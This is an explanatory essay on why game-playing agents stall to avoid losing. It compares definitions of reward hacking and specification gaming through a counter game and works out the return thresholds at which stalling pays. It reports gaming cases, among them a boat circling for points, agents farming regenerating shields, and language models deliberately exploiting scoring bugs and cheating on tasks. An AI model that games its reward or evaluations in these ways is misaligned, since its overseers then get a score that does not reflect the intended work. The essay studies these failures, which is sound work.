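# Stalling to avoid losing in reinforcement learning: reward hacking or a badly specified reward

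## What a stalling agent does, and the terms needed to describe it

Some game-playing programs stop the game when they are close to losing. The Tetris player in Murphy's *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) pauses the game just before the piece that would end it, and leaves it paused. Others have withheld the serve in a tennis game or retreated endlessly from an opponent.

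Stalling means acting, or declining to act, so that a game does not reach its result. A program that stalls is maximising a number, and the dispute is over whether the program exploited that number or the designer chose the wrong one. Descriptions of such cases use the labels "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", which authors define in conflicting ways. Neither label is useful without knowing what the program was maximising and how it chose its moves. It also matters whether the game was still winnable when the program stopped it.

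### A game with counters

In a game small enough to work out by hand, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever removes the last counter wins. One player is a program, and the software that runs the game accepts a third command from it, *wait*, which leaves the pile unchanged and does not pass the turn. The program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 while the game is unfinished.

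In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, the program is the *agent* and everything outside it, including the opponent, is the *environment*. In each step, the agent sends a command, called an *action*, and the environment returns the new pile (after the opponent's reply, if there is one) and a number, called the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, for instance "take two whenever there are two to take". An *episode* is one run of the game, from the opening pile to wherever it stops.

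*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that gives such environments a standard form. The *reset* function begins an episode, and the *step* function carries out an action and returns the new observation and reward. Only *step* advances the simulation, so a stalling agent's waiting is an action like any other, with its own reward.

The *return* is the total of the rewards over an episode. Suppose the pile starts at seven. The agent takes one, the opponent one, the agent two, the opponent two, and the agent picks up the last counter. The rewards over the agent's three steps are 0, 0 and +1, so the return is 1. Many systems also apply a *discount factor*, with the symbol γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Counting from the agent's first move, the return is then

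G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and at γ = 0.9 the same win is worth 0.81. If the agent opens by taking two instead, the opponent takes two, the agent one, and the opponent the last two. The rewards are 0 and −1, and the return is −0.9. Discounting keeps the total finite when a game has no fixed end: a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. It also makes an early loss count for more than a late one.

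The reward a designer writes may not match what the designer wants. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of a household robot whose designer wants a clean house with everything in its place. If the robot is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, it may push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. The tidy house is the *intended objective*, and the number the robot receives is the *proxy reward*.

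### Learning by playing

The simplest learner for the counter game keeps a table with one entry for every pairing of a pile size and a command. Each entry estimates the return that follows when the agent gives that command at that pile. All entries start at 0. The agent plays, mostly giving the command with the highest entry and now and then a random one. After each game the learning algorithm moves every entry that came into play a fraction of the way towards the return that actually followed:

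new estimate = old estimate + α × (return that followed − old estimate)

With α = 0.1 and no discounting, if an agent facing three counters takes one and loses, the table entry for that command falls from 0 to −0.1. A second such loss lowers it to −0.19. Twenty would lower it to about −0.88, though the agent will have switched to commands with higher entries well before then. Each entry is a running average of what came after the command, and the table contains no forecast of the opponent's reply.

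The random moves are meant to keep the agent from settling on a policy too soon. For example, an agent facing four counters may have tried taking one only once, early on, and then lost because of a later mistake. The entry for that move is now negative, and if the agent never tries the move again, the entry stays negative, however good the move is. Trial and error can end in a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves even though a quite different policy would score higher.

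For games too large for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program trained with such a network. AlphaZero was given only the rules, started from random play and played only against itself. A loss scored −1, a draw 0 and a win +1, and training adjusted the network to reduce the gap between predicted and actual outcomes.

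### How an episode ends

A finished game gives the learner a complete return. Many training games stop before they finish because the experimenter limits the number of steps, so the algorithm needs a rule for handling the part that was not played.

Towers and colleagues distinguish two ways a run can end. *Termination* happens when the game reaches an end state, such as when a player takes the last counter. *Truncation* happens when the experimenter stops the run for a reason outside the game, such as a limit of a hundred steps. No rewards follow a termination, so the algorithm counts future rewards as 0. After a truncation, it estimates the rewards that would have followed. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast graphics-processor routines for reinforcement learning, follows the same convention.

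Treating the end of an episode as a termination or a truncation changes how the agent behaves. In a racing example from Towers and colleagues, a car has to complete a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent should drive flat out, because it loses nothing if the car would crash just beyond the line. If the finish is a truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but somewhat slower on the last lap.

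Suppose the agent in the counter game faces three counters and waits until the step limit, and that earlier games have produced an estimate of −1 for play from three counters. Ignoring discounting, if the algorithm records a truncation, it adds that −1 to the zero rewards from waiting, and the entry for waiting moves towards −1. If it records a termination, the return is 0 and the entry moves towards 0, even though the moves and rewards are the same in both cases. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports a comparable effect in an experiment on a small grid with two goals, where a learner that treated the time limit as a termination failed to find the best policy for unlimited time.

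The distinction between terminations and cut-offs is less clear in board games, because some cut-offs come with a score. Chess has terminations that prevent endless play. Under the version in *ChessArena* (2025), a testbed in which language models play chess, the game is a draw when the same position has occurred five times, or after 75 consecutive moves without a capture or a pawn advance. *ChessArena* also declares a draw when a game runs past 200 moves, a limit that is not part of the rules of chess. When training AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues similarly stopped chess and shogi games that ran past a maximum length and scored them as draws. For the player, a cut-off with a score works as another rule of the game, and a side that is losing badly at the limit still gets the score for a draw, halfway between a win and a loss.

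### Programs that look ahead

A program can also play well without having learned anything. A search program tries out continuations from the current position in a copy of the game, scores the positions where it stops, and plays the first move of the best-scoring line. It starts a new search on its next turn. With four counters on the table, a search three moves deep (its own move, the reply, its own move again) finds that taking one wins against either reply. The program's choice of move depends on how far ahead it searches and how it scores the positions where it stops.

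An agent can also combine learning with search. AlphaZero used a trained network to steer its search towards promising lines, and searched about 80 thousand chess positions a second. The 2016 version of Stockfish, then the champion chess program, searched about 70 million a second and scored positions by features that people had devised, such as material and king safety.

Murphy's program chooses its moves by search. In the abstract of a conference talk, Murphy divides the work between two programs: one derives a measure of "winning" from a recording of a person playing, and the other searches for the button presses that "win" the most. The second runs on an emulator, software that reproduces the games console exactly and can save its state and return to it. It tries a sequence of buttons, reads the result from the console's memory, goes back, and tries another. It keeps forty candidate futures,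 each between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly one to thirteen seconds of play, and commits to only ten frames before searching again. As it plays, it shifts the odds in favour of button sequences that seem to help, but it has no training phase in which losing thousands of games of Tetris would make it less likely to repeat the moves that lost them. Strictly, it has no reward either. The measure of "winning" takes the place of one, so any claim that this program exploited its reward must be a claim about that measure.

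### Two meanings of "lost"

Suppose three counters are on the table and it is the agent's turn. If the agent takes one, the opponent takes the other two. If the agent takes two, the opponent takes the last one. If the agent waits, three remain. This is a *lost position* in the strict sense, meaning that no available play can win against an opponent who answers correctly. The agent might still win if the opponent makes a mistake.

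A player facing four counters can win by taking one, which leaves the opponent facing three. An agent that always takes two when it can will leave two and lose every time, so for this agent the position is as good as lost. If the agent waits at three counters, it avoids a loss that skill could not have prevented. If it waits at four, it also passes up a win, and better training or a deeper search might have removed the reason to wait.

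In the counter game, anyone can check which case applies by listing the moves. This is much harder in a video game, where an observer watching a program stall will usually see only that it was doing badly. Murphy gives clear examples of the strict kind from Super Mario Bros., where Mario will die whatever buttons the program presses once he is too close to an enemy at speed, or halfway through a jump that is too short for the pit. Murphy also gives an example of the other kind, from the same program playing the arcade-style game Bubble Bobble, where the position was lost only under the candidate futures the program was holding. It paused at a dangerous moment for about a thousand frames, discarding one future after another until a good one turned up at random, then unpaused and killed three monsters.

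### Avoiding a loss and collecting points

An agent may also fail to finish a game because continuing to play earns more reward than finishing. If each *wait* in the counter game earned 0.1, then at γ = 0.99 waiting forever would return 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, compared with 1 for winning immediately. An agent that maximises this return will wait even when only one counter is left and taking it would win the game. Under the original reward, waiting earns nothing, so an agent that has learned the value of its moves will take the counter. An easily won position is therefore a fair first test of whether an agent is stalling to avoid losing or to collect reward, though a badly trained agent can fail the test for other reasons.

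In Super Mario Bros., Murphy observes, Mario can stay out of danger for a long time by standing at the start of the level until the clock runs out, but he gains nothing by it. The second level has a ledge with four coins, which add to the score. Early versions of Murphy's program made Mario jump up to collect them, which led him into a dead end. Instead of turning back, he kept jumping against the wall until the clock ran out.

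## How reward hacking and specification gaming are defined

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of an agent that collects points instead of finishing. The agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would go with finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than any boat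 could score by completing the course normally.

The boat stays in the lagoon to collect points, like the agent in the counter game that earns 0.1 for every *wait*. Even a boat that could win every race would score more in the lagoon, so better driving would not make it leave. An agent that waits only to avoid the −1 for losing has less reason to wait as its play improves. Most definitions of reward hacking clearly cover the boat, but they disagree much more about the agent that waits to avoid a loss.

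### The definitions in words

The same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave reward hacking its own section, which describes the problem without formally defining it. A designer writes a reward to capture an informal intent, and an agent can "game" the reward with a solution that is valid in some literal sense but does not meet the intent. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make more messes to clean up.

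On this description, the behaviour must earn reward under the rule as written but fail the rule's purpose. The agent does not have to know that purpose. In the paper's most extreme example, an agent finds a programming error in the code that computes its reward and uses it to collect an enormous amount. The paper describes this, from the agent's point of view, as "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

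Amodei and colleagues also list causes of reward hacking. The agent may see only part of what the designer cares about, as when the robot closes its eyes, or it may be able to tamper with the hardware that computes the reward. The cause closest to stalling is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Their example is a robot whose use of bleach normally rises with the amount of cleaning it does. If the designer rewards the use of bleach, the robot can earn reward by pouring it down the drain. In the counter game, an agent that plays every game to the end can avoid the −1 only by winning, but once it can wait, it can also avoid the −1 by stalling.

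Specification gaming is usually defined as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This definition comes from *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In one of its examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

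This definition covers more than rewards. A student who copies a classmate's homework is gaming a specification, and so is a simulated robot that exploits faulty physics to slide along the ground instead of walking. Krakovna and colleagues count both the reward and the training environment as part of the specification. By that standard, a designer who leaves a *wait* command in the counter game may have misspecified the task even if the rewards of +1, −1 and 0 are correct.

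They also attribute these behaviours to misspecification, not to the learning algorithm. They add that gaming is a good sign for someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given number. This fits the boat, which found a better way to score than racing. It is a worse fit for an agent that waits at four counters because it never learned to take one, since that agent has not done well even on the literal objective.

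Unexpected solutions range from the flipped block to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues say they know of no objective way to tell the two kinds apart, and no later definition solves this problem. The difference depends on what the designer wanted, so anyone applying the definition has to find that out first.

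### A test that compares two rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced the designer's intent with a second reward function, which made a mathematical definition possible. Write J₁(π) for the average return of policy π under the reward R₁, and J₂(π) for its average return under R₂. The pair of rewards is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

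J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If R₁ is the proxy reward and R₂ the intended objective, a switch from policy π to policy π′ counts as hacking only if the agent scores strictly higher on R₁ and strictly lower on R₂. Neither policy has to be optimal. Skalse and colleagues deliberately allow for suboptimal policies because trained agents often end up with them.

They illustrate the test with a robot that cleans a house of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the robot earns 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. If it earns reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning just the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2.

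The counter game shows how the test applies to stalling. Suppose the intended objective is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, so that its average is the chance of winning. Three counters are left on the agent's turn, and it can either play on by taking one or wait forever. If it plays on, an opponent who never errs takes the remaining two and wins. A weaker opponent takes only one of the two in three games out of ten, which lets the agent take the last counter and win. Playing on against the weaker opponent therefore gives an average return of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

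| Opponent | Agent's policy | Average return | Chance of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | Play on | −1 | 0 |
| Never errs | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Errs in 3 games out of 10 | Play on | −0.4 | 30% |
| Errs in 3 games out of 10 | Wait | 0 | 0 |

Against the opponent that never makes a mistake, switching from playing on to waiting raises the return from −1 to 0 and leaves the chance of winning at 0. The second inequality would need 0 to be greater than 0, so the pair does not meet the definition. Against the weaker opponent, the switch raises the return from −0.4 to 0 and gives up a 30% chance of winning. Both inequalities hold, so the pair is hackable. The reward, the commands and the waiting seen on the screen are the same in both cases, and only the opponent differs.

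The result also depends on how the designer values unfinished games. Suppose the opponent is a person and the designer wants games to end, so an unfinished game is worth −0.5 and a finished loss 0. Stalling then leaves the designer worse off even when the agent had no chance of winning, and the pair is hackable against both opponents. Anyone who says that stalling in a hopeless position does no harm is assuming that only wins matter.

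### How strict the test is

The main result of Skalse and colleagues is that very few pairs of rewards are unhackable. If the set of policies includes every stochastic policy (one that chooses actions according to probabilities), a pair is unhackable only when both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. If the set of policies is finite, there is always at least one unhackable pair that meets neither condition.

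A game with four counters, which the agent can win by taking one, illustrates both halves of this result. Suppose the opponent never errs and always replies in the same way, and the agent always gives the same command at a given pile. Each of the agent's policies then wins (return 1, intended value 1), loses (return −1, intended value 0) or waits forever (return 0, intended value 0). The two measures never rank a pair of these outcomes in opposite orders, so the reward is not hackable over these policies. Now let the agent choose at random, taking one 30% of the time and two otherwise, and playing correctly afterwards. This policy returns −0.4 and wins 30% of its games. Waiting forever has a higher return but wins no games, so the reward is hackable once random policies are included. The best policy under this reward is still to take one and win, as the designer wants, so a reward can be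 hackable in this sense even though a fully trained agent would never stall.

The test also does not depend on the size of a difference. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small simulated room in which a robot can either carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, where a sensor cannot detect it. A hand-written policy that hid the dirt had an average final sensor reward of 24.0 and disposed of nothing. An honest policy had an average of 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 of the four pieces of dirt. Osei treats the two sensor scores as statistically indistinguishable, but on those averages, the 0.1-point difference is enough for a reversal, because the policy that disposed of less dirt has the higher sensor reward.

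Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement for an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". They also argue that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. If a designer rewarded an agent for the exact opposite of the intended objective, results would get worse with training, but nobody would say the agent had hacked a proxy.

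Their solution is to add a *base policy*, a reference for ordinary behaviour such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when training on that proxy gives a policy π with a lower true return than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where R is the true reward. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. The cars trained on it blocked the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, which is total commuting time with a minus sign in front, fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. Laidlaw and colleagues found a drop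 below the base policy in all five environments that they tested.

In the counter game, suppose the base policy plays every game to the end. Against the opponent who errs in three games out of ten, the reward and the intended objective agree on every finished game, because a win scores higher than a loss on both. They diverge when the agent waits, which the base policy never does. Waiting wins no games, whereas ordinary play would have won 30%, so an agent that learns to wait is reward hacking. Against the opponent who never errs, the base policy wins no games, and the intended value is 0 at every step. Because this value never varies, the reward cannot correlate with it. The reward therefore does not qualify as a proxy, and the definition cannot be used to decide whether stalling is reward hacking.

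With four counters, if the base policy usually takes one and wins, an agent that waits does worse than the base policy and is reward hacking. The reward is still not hackable as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, because they apply that word only to proxies whose *best* policy does worse than the base policy, and the best policy here wins. Under Skalse's test, the same reward was hackable once the agent could choose at random. Calling a reward "hackable" is therefore ambiguous unless the definition is given.

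### Three ways of using the terms

Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing, an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. They distinguish cases where the reward was flawed from cases where the environment allowed something the designers had assumed nobody would do. Experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II produced an example of each. In the first, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had regenerating shields, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. In the second, agents ran out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in program took over and fought competently for them.

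Dharna and colleagues file the case of the runaway agents under environments because the researchers fixed it by changing how the software handled the boundary. They say it would belong under rewards if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving. They call the line between the two categories "fuzzy", and it seems to depend more on the fix than on the behaviour. The counter game is ambiguous in the same way, since its designer could either remove the *wait* command or penalise the agent for using it.

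The boat, the shield farmers and the waiting agent all learned from a reward. Language models can game a task that gives them no reward, so the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" have diverged in meaning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. This definition can be applied to a single action and needs no base policy or second reward. The paper studies models already in use and keeps "reward hacking" mostly for what happens during training, though a footnote acknowledges that others use it for exploiting any evaluation.

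Their condition that the action "scores highly" is ambiguous when applied to stalling. In a hopeless position, waiting gets the highest score available, but that score is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Stalling therefore meets the condition if "highly" means better than the alternatives, but not if it means near the top of the scale.

In this second usage, reward hacking is the reinforcement learning case of specification gaming. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that whether a model has hacked its reward depends on the model, the reward it trained on and the true reward, so nobody can tell from the behaviour alone. Murphy's Tetris program could therefore be gaming a specification but not hacking a reward, because it plays by search and never trained on a reward.

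A third, narrower usage, which implies that the model knows its behaviour is unwanted, has spread in writing about language models since 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. METR argues that the models had not misunderstood what users wanted, because they disavowed cheating when asked and showed awareness that users did not want it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes many of this year's cases as looking "deliberate and premeditated", and a LessWrong post is titled *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*. METR does not make knowledge a condition of reward hacking, but it calls the behaviour cheating, which normally implies knowing the rules.

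Whether a model knew it was going against its instructions matters in practice, because clearer instructions might help a model that misread them, while a model that understood them and went ahead anyway has a different problem. Determining whether a model knew requires evidence, whichever term is used for the behavior.

Steven Byrnes, in *steve2152's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the AI Alignment Forum, objects to the newer usage. He agrees that lying and cheating by o3, one of OpenAI's language models, is bad, but does not see why people call it reward hacking. He defines the term as getting a high reinforcement learning reward through strategies that the people who set up the reward did not want. METR partly concedes the point in a footnote, which a commenter quotes in a discussion of the confusion around the term. The models receive no reward for their scores on METR's tests,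 but METR takes their behaviour there as evidence that they learned to cheat during training, where cheating was rewarded.

The older cases give another reason not to make knowledge a requirement. Nobody asked whether the agent steering the speedboat knew it was supposed to race. In a 2021 competition, agents playing the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points instead of pursuing the game's final goal. Dharna and colleagues write that these agents did not know the behaviour was undesirable, but still classify it as reward hacking. A knowledge requirement would exclude both of these cases. It would also exclude the counter-game agent, whose table of estimated returns has no entry for what the designer wanted. The broader meaning is the useful one for game-playing programs, and a writer can state separately that a language model knows an act is unwanted when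 it does.

### When neither label fits

A chess player who can no longer win may still be able to force a draw. For example, a player who has lost most of their pieces may be able to check the enemy king on every move, so that it can never escape and the same positions repeat until the game is drawn. This looks much like stalling, since the player repeats moves, makes no progress and avoids a defeat.

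Forcing a draw to avoid a loss is also good chess, since tournaments award 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. Doubling the tournament score and subtracting 1 gives AlphaZero's training reward of +1, 0 and −1. The two therefore rank every policy in the same order, and no set of policies contains the reversal that Skalse's test requires for hacking. The program did what its designers wanted for the reason they wanted it, so this is neither reward hacking nor a misspecified reward.

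A draw in chess and an unfinished counter game both score 0, which is better than the −1 for a loss. But the rules of chess make a draw a result, and the people who set up the training value it as one. A draw awarded by a move limit in the software, like the one in AlphaZero's training, is less clear. If a player shuffles a piece back and forth until the game reaches the limit, whether that is gaming the specification depends on why the limit exists. If its only purpose is to save computing time, nobody meant it to help a losing side avoid a loss.

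### A word for a behaviour and a word for a reward

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward misspecification and reward hacking in a way that lets both apply to the same case. A reward is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves a model towards outputs that score well on the proxy reward and worse on the true objective. Under these definitions, a reward can be misspecified before any agent has trained on it, and an agent may then go on to hack it.

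The speedboat is an example of both reward hacking and a misspecified reward. OpenAI connects the two, saying that a misspecified reward function encourages an agent to subvert its environment. If the boat had never found the lagoon, its reward would have been just as misspecified, but the boat would not have hacked it. Calling a reward misspecified is only a mild criticism of its designer. Amodei and colleagues argued that good objectives are hard to write for general reasons, and that bad ones don't simply show incompetence in individual designers. Dharna and colleagues add that most experienced researchers expect a new reward function to have loopholes.

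A mismatch can also be harmless, as in the hopeless position at three counters. A designer who cares only about wins is indifferent between losing and waiting there, but the reward is higher for waiting. If preserving the order includes preserving ties, the reward is misspecified, but there is nothing to hack under Skalse's test and the designer loses nothing. The position is therefore an example of the distinction between reward hacking and ordinary misspecification that Osei attributes to Skalse and colleagues.

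An agent that waits at four counters is harder to label. The best policy under its reward is to take one counter and win, as the designer wants, so it is possible to stop the waiting without changing the reward. By Laidlaw's definition, the agent is reward hacking if ordinary play would have won more often. But it also gets a return of 0 when it could have got 1, which is most plainly described as a failure to learn the game.

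## When stalling earns the highest return

In some positions, though not the one with four counters, waiting is the best policy under the reward, so a better learning algorithm would only learn to wait sooner. A short calculation shows which positions these are.

### The threshold for stalling

Let p be the agent's chance of winning if it plays the game to the end. A win earns +1 and a loss −1, so without discounting the average return from playing on is

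p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Waiting forever returns 0, so playing on is better when p is above one half and worse when p is below it. An agent with a 40% chance of winning gets −0.2 on average by playing on, so it does better to wait, even though waiting gives up its chance of winning. A designer who cares only about wins wants the agent to play on whenever p is above zero. When p is between zero and one half, switching to waiting raises the return and lowers the chance of a win, which is the reversal that Skalse's test is meant to detect.

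The value of p depends on the position, the opponent and the agent's later moves, so a weak agent is below the threshold in more positions than a strong one. When two players are equally good, each starts with p near one half, so whichever falls slightly behind already has a reason to stall.

The formula compares waiting forever with playing to the end, but an agent can also play on now and wait later. Suppose six counters remain, and the opponent takes one 20% of the time when it should take two. The agent takes one, leaving five. If the opponent errs, the agent faces four counters and can win. Otherwise it faces three and has one more 20% chance of winning. If it plays to the end, its chance of winning is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, for an expected return of −0.28. If it plays on at six but waits whenever it reaches three, its expected return is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. This is higher than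 the return from either playing to the end or waiting at once, although the agent wins only 20% of its games instead of the 36% it would win by playing to the end.

Without discounting, the agent gives up no return by playing on as long as the next exchange cannot lose the game. So a well-trained agent that can stop at any time has no reason to stop early and will tend to stall when it is one move from defeat.

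An unfinished game need not be worth 0. If it is worth d, waiting is better when 2p − 1 is less than d, that is, when

p < (1 + d) / 2

If an unfinished game gives a reward of d = −0.5, the agent should wait only when its chance of winning is below 25%. At d = 0.5, it should wait when that chance is below 75%. The threshold reaches zero only at d = −1, when an unfinished game gives the same reward as a loss. For a win reward of W and a loss reward of L, the threshold is (d − L)/(W − L). If a win gives 1 and an unfinished game gives 0, raising the penalty for losing from 1 to 10 moves the threshold from 50% to 10/11, or about 91%. A designer who increases the penalty for losing to encourage better play therefore makes stalling the higher-return choice in more positions.

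### Discounting a loss

When the discount factor γ is below 1, an agent can increase its return by delaying a loss it cannot escape. If a loss gives a reward of −1, a loss T steps from now is worth −γ^T now. At γ = 0.99, that is −0.90 after 10 steps, −0.37 after 100 and −0.05 after 300. An agent that makes ten decisions a second can therefore remove 95% of the penalty by stalling for 30 seconds. At γ = 1, the loss counts as −1 whenever it comes, so stalling helps only if the agent never finishes.

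Delay shrinks the discounted value of wins as well as losses. If the agent waits T steps and then plays a game that finishes quickly, its return is roughly γ^T × (2p − 1), where p is its probability of winning. Waiting moves this return toward zero, so the agent should play at once if p is above one half and wait as long as it can if p is below one half. This is the same threshold below which never finishing is better than playing.

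The win probability needed to justify playing on rises if wins take longer than losses. If a win would take 100 steps and a loss 10, playing on is worth 0.37p − 0.90(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. This is positive only when p is above about 71%. So in a game where a single mistake loses quickly and winning takes many steps, an agent at γ = 0.99 can earn a higher expected return by stalling even when it is much more likely to win than lose.

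### Step limits in the learner's estimates

Whether an agent learns to stall also depends on whether the learning algorithm treats a step limit as a termination or a truncation. Many algorithms update an estimate after every step, moving it towards a target. For tasks with no time limit of their own, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* gives the target as

r + γ × v(s′)

where r is the reward just received and v(s′) is the current estimate for the situation that follows. The algorithm should drop the second term only at a termination, and the common mistake is to drop it at the experimenter's step limit too.

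Suppose an agent can retreat from an opponent for 150 steps before it runs out of room and loses, but the experimenter stops each training run after 100. If the algorithm wrongly treats the stop as a termination, the target for the last step is 0, and the agent learns to value retreating as if it avoided the loss. If the algorithm treats the stop as a cut-off, the target includes the estimated loss 50 steps later, provided that the agent has learned this estimate from runs that started at later positions. If losing gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the value of retreating from the start then approaches −0.99^150, or about −0.22. Without discounting, it is −1.

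Correct handling does not remove the incentive to stall when the agent can wait forever. Suppose the estimate at three counters starts at −1 and each update replaces it with the full target. The target for the first wait is 0 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, and the target for the second is about −0.98. After a hundred updates the estimate is about −0.37, and it keeps approaching 0. The algorithm has made no error, since waiting forever does return 0 under this reward.

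Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a match with a final whistle. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the agent should then see how much time remains, and illustrates this with the Last Moment problem. The agent can stay where it is for 0 or jump for +1, but jumping traps it, and it then receives −1 on every later step. In an episode of three steps, jumping at once returns 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and jumping on the last step returns 1. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn to wait until the last step to jump, but without that information every step before a jump looks the same, and the best the agent can do is never jump.

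A time limit can also make standing still earn the highest return. In the paper's grid with two goals, each move carried a penalty of 1 and episodes ended after three steps. An agent given the time learned to stay put when it was too far from either goal to arrive before the episode ended. Without that information, the agent moved toward the nearest goal even when it could not reach it.

### Rewards for staying alive

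Designers often add a small bonus for each step an agent survives. If the bonus is b and the agent can survive forever by waiting, waiting returns b/(1 − γ), which replaces d in the threshold. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.005 makes waiting worth 0.5, so the agent should wait unless its chance of winning is above 75%. Once b is larger than 1 − γ (0.01 in this case), waiting is worth more than a certain win. This holds no matter how many moves the win takes, because the agent keeps collecting the bonus until the game ends.

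The bonus does harm because winning ends it. If a new game started immediately and the learner counted its rewards as part of the same run, the agent would collect b per step whether or not it finished games. The bonus would then cancel out of the comparison, and the threshold would return to one half.

The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. In one experiment in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained at γ = 1 without seeing how much time remained learned to actively stay in place, which earned them the bonus. Agents that could see the remaining time earned a higher return by hopping forward and throwing themselves ahead just before time ran out. Standing still is therefore better described as poor learning that settled on a safe source of reward.

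A survival reward came closer to producing true stalling in an experiment from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). They trained agents on Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river shooting enemies, and rewarded them for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's score. Some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running, so they survived without flying anywhere. The survival reward caused a problem only where the simulator offered a way to survive without playing. It did no damage for most agents, and larger networks steered better, lived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

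Pan and colleagues also found a case in which better agents were more likely to stop. In a traffic simulation, they rewarded high average speed, as Laidlaw and colleagues later did. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, while agents with larger networks stopped them on the ramp. Under the reward of +1, −1 and 0, more skill gives an agent less reason to stall because it raises p. In the traffic simulation, stopping on the ramp scored best, so more skill made agents better at finding that policy.

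### When a means is rewarded as an end

Designers usually want an agent to survive in a game because survival makes winning possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies rewards that confuse terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to terminal ones. A reward that gives even a little weight to an instrumental goal can produce the worst possible behaviour.

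The example has three states. The first, where the agent spends most of its time, gives a reward of 0. On each step that the agent tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the first state. The agent's score is its average reward per step over unlimited time.

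With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the values in their diagram, an agent that always moves on needs 17 steps on average for a full round, spending 15 in the first state and one in each of the others. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the lowest average of any policy.

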